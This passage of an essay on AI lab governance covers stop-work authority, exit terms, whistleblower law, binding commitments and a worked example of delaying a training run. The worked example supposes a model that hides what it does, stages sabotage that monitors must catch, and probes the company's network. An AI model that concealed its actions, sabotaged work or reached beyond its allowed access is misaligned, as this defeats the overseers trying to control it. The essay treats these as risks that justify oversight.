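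An AI lab could let the engineers who supervise a training run pause it without asking anyone. They can save the model's current state and resume later, so a mistaken pause would delay the run but not ruin it. The water company's experience suggests keeping other useful work ready for the computers, because engineers will find it easier to pause a run if thousands of expensive chips won't sit idle. Someone other than the manager responsible for the deadline should decide when to restart.

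### Pay and exit terms

A right to object or stop is less useful to people who cannot afford to lose their jobs. Suppose a researcher has $2 million of shares that vest in four equal yearly instalments. If she resigns eleven months into a year, she loses $500,000 that she has nearly finished earning. If the shares vest monthly, she has already received most of that money, and staying another month would bring her about $42,000. She still gives up her future pay by resigning, but she no longer has a large financial reason to keep quiet until a particular date.

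A company should not be able to take away a former employee's vested shares, whatever that person says about it. OpenAI's old exit agreements show how much pressure a threat to those shares can create. A company can promise in the original employment contract never to ask for an agreement that puts vested shares at risk. It can also let people sell vested shares regularly, so that their savings do not depend on the company's next funding round.

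People who leave may also need a lawyer, a few months' income or a new visa sponsor. An independent fund could provide these without asking the former employer to judge their reasons for leaving. Microsoft's job offers in 2023 similarly let OpenAI's staff threaten to resign at little risk.

Generous exit terms can work against a lab that wants to be careful. If they mainly help its most worried staff to leave, those who remain may be less cautious. The terms can also make it easier for people to join a rival and speed up its work. A lab could reserve extra payments for people who stay out of the race for a year, but it should not make anyone's freedom to speak depend on whether they do so.

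### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. Developers of frontier models may not punish covered employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not use contracts to prevent such reports. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter.

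The act covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not qualify, although older Californian law protects employees generally when they report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so it would not clearly protect a researcher like Tomek Korbak, whose dispute with OpenAI concerned what he told METR.

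Federal whistleblower protection specifically for AI workers is still a proposal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers to public safety, even if no law has been broken. Those who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Covering dangers that break no law would address one of the main complaints in the 2024 open letter, that much of what worried AI staff was legal.

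The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and lets them report directly to the authorities. They may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report must prove that it had another reason. But the directive covers only breaches of the law, not every danger, and frontier labs do much of their research in California and London, outside the EU.

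Legal protection mostly helps after a company has retaliated. A court may award a researcher money years later, but by then the model she warned about is already in use, and the court cannot easily restore her colleagues' trust. The law is more useful if it makes companies careful about how they treat the next person who objects.

### Promises that are hard to drop

All these measures help individuals, but someone who objects during a race has to argue under pressure from a deadline. A conditional commitment lets an organisation settle part of the argument earlier, before it has spent the money or knows whom the rule will inconvenience. The condition should be something people can measure, such as the share of planted sabotage attempts that a lab's monitors catch. The commitment should also specify who does the measuring and what happens if the result is unclear.

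A written condition does little if the people it restrains can set it aside. After a seal failed on a shuttle flight in 1985, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight. In 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause before the promise had required a long stop. A company could make such changes harder by requiring a year's notice and by not applying them to models it has already begun to plan. The biologists who met at Asilomar had an easier promise to keep, because their halt was due to end once they had assessed the hazards.

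An outside judge can decide whether the condition has been met. The judge needs access to the evidence, an income that does not depend on the decision, and the power to delay the work or at least publish a refusal. Outside judges can also be too lenient. The NRC, which is independent of the companies that own reactors, departed from its own 14-day limit at Palo Verde. If judges publish their reasons for each decision, other people can notice when they are too lenient.

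The organisation also needs to check regularly whether its rival is racing. General Groves required so much evidence to rule out a German bomb that he might never have obtained it. A lab could instead estimate every three months how far behind its rivals are, and state what evidence would change the estimate. The people who make the estimate should not depend on the project for their careers, and they should report disagreements, as the American Army and Navy did when they doubted the missile gap. Staff should see as much of the estimate as security allows.

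A check on rivals' progress also has to be able to change the plan. American intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of Soviet missiles in September 1961, but nobody had agreed beforehand that a smaller Soviet force would mean a smaller American one. A lab could decide in advance that if its lead over rivals is longer than a proposed pause, it will not use competition as a reason to skip the pause.

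### One lab, one training run

A hypothetical lab plans a 90-day training run. Tests on smaller models suggest that the new model will be good at hiding what it is doing. A year earlier, the lab promised not to start such a run unless its monitors caught at least 90% of planted sabotage attempts. The monitors now catch 82%, and the lab's engineers think they need eight weeks to reach 90%. The chief executive wants to start on time because she has heard that a rival is only a month behind.

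Winning is again worth 100 to the lab, losing 40 and a disaster 0. The risk of disaster, including any from the rival's model, is 12% if the lab starts now and 6% if it waits. If there is no disaster and the rival is four months behind, the lab has a 90% chance of winning if it starts now and 85% if it waits. If the rival is one month behind, these chances are 70% and 45%. With the rival four months behind, starting now is therefore worth 0.88 × (0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 40), or 82.7.

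| Rival's position | Start now | Wait eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Four months behind | 0.88 × 94 = 82.7 | 0.94 × 91 = 85.5 |
| One month behind | 0.88 × 82 = 72.2 | 0.94 × 67 = 63.0 |

The lab does better to wait if the rival is four months behind and to start if the rival is one month behind. If these are the only possibilities, the lab should wait when it is at least 77% sure that the rival is four months behind. A rumour is a poor basis for this decision, so a few days spent checking it could be very valuable. People outside the lab who gain nothing from its victory would want it to wait in both cases, because waiting halves their risk, and this is a reason to let an outsider judge whether the lab has kept its promise.

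| When | What happens | Measure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before the planned start | Engineers read a story about a model like theirs and look for sabotage their monitors would miss | Training | They treat it as paperwork |
| Five weeks before | An engineer objects to the start date and must get a written answer within ten working days | Dissent channel | Managers choose a friendly panel |
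| Three weeks before | Analysts conclude that the rival is very probably four months behind | Rival check | The analysts' jobs depend on the project |
| Two weeks before | An outside evaluator confirms the 82%, and the lab postpones the run | Binding commitment | The lab rewrites the promise |
| Day 40 of the postponed run | An engineer sees the model probing the company's network and pauses it | Stop-work authority | She fears blame for the delay |
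| Day 42 | A manager restarts the run without an investigation, and a safety engineer tells the attorney general | Legal protection | The danger falls short of the legal definition |
| A month later | The safety engineer resigns, keeps her vested shares and explains why in public | Exit terms | Colleagues with more to lose stay silent |

The measures partly make up for each other's failures. If the lab had rewritten its promise, the board would still have learned of the 82% from the engineer's objection, provided that unresolved objections went to the board automatically. But all the measures can fail together if the same executives choose the panel, employ the analysts, pay the evaluator and approve the restart.

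### Does a careful lab just lose its place?

Executives may object that while their lab waits for panels and evaluators, a less careful rival will overtake it and the world will be no safer. This is a serious objection to a long unilateral pause. In the example, the lab loses a lot by waiting when its rival is only a month behind. If that rival is reckless enough, waiting might raise the total risk of disaster.

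Concern about delay is a much weaker objection to most of the measures here. Fair exit terms and whistleblower protection do not delay a training run, and the NRC's trials suggest that a panel can answer an objection in less than two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both survived short pauses in 2026. Careful work can also save time if it prevents an accident that would force a much longer stop.

The objection is also hard to reconcile with the reason for racing. A lab that claims the world is safer if it wins must expect to behave differently from its rivals when its own model looks dangerous. If no evidence could make it stop, its victory would offer little protection. A lab that would lose too much by waiting alone can still promise to wait if its rivals do, and let outsiders check that it keeps its word.
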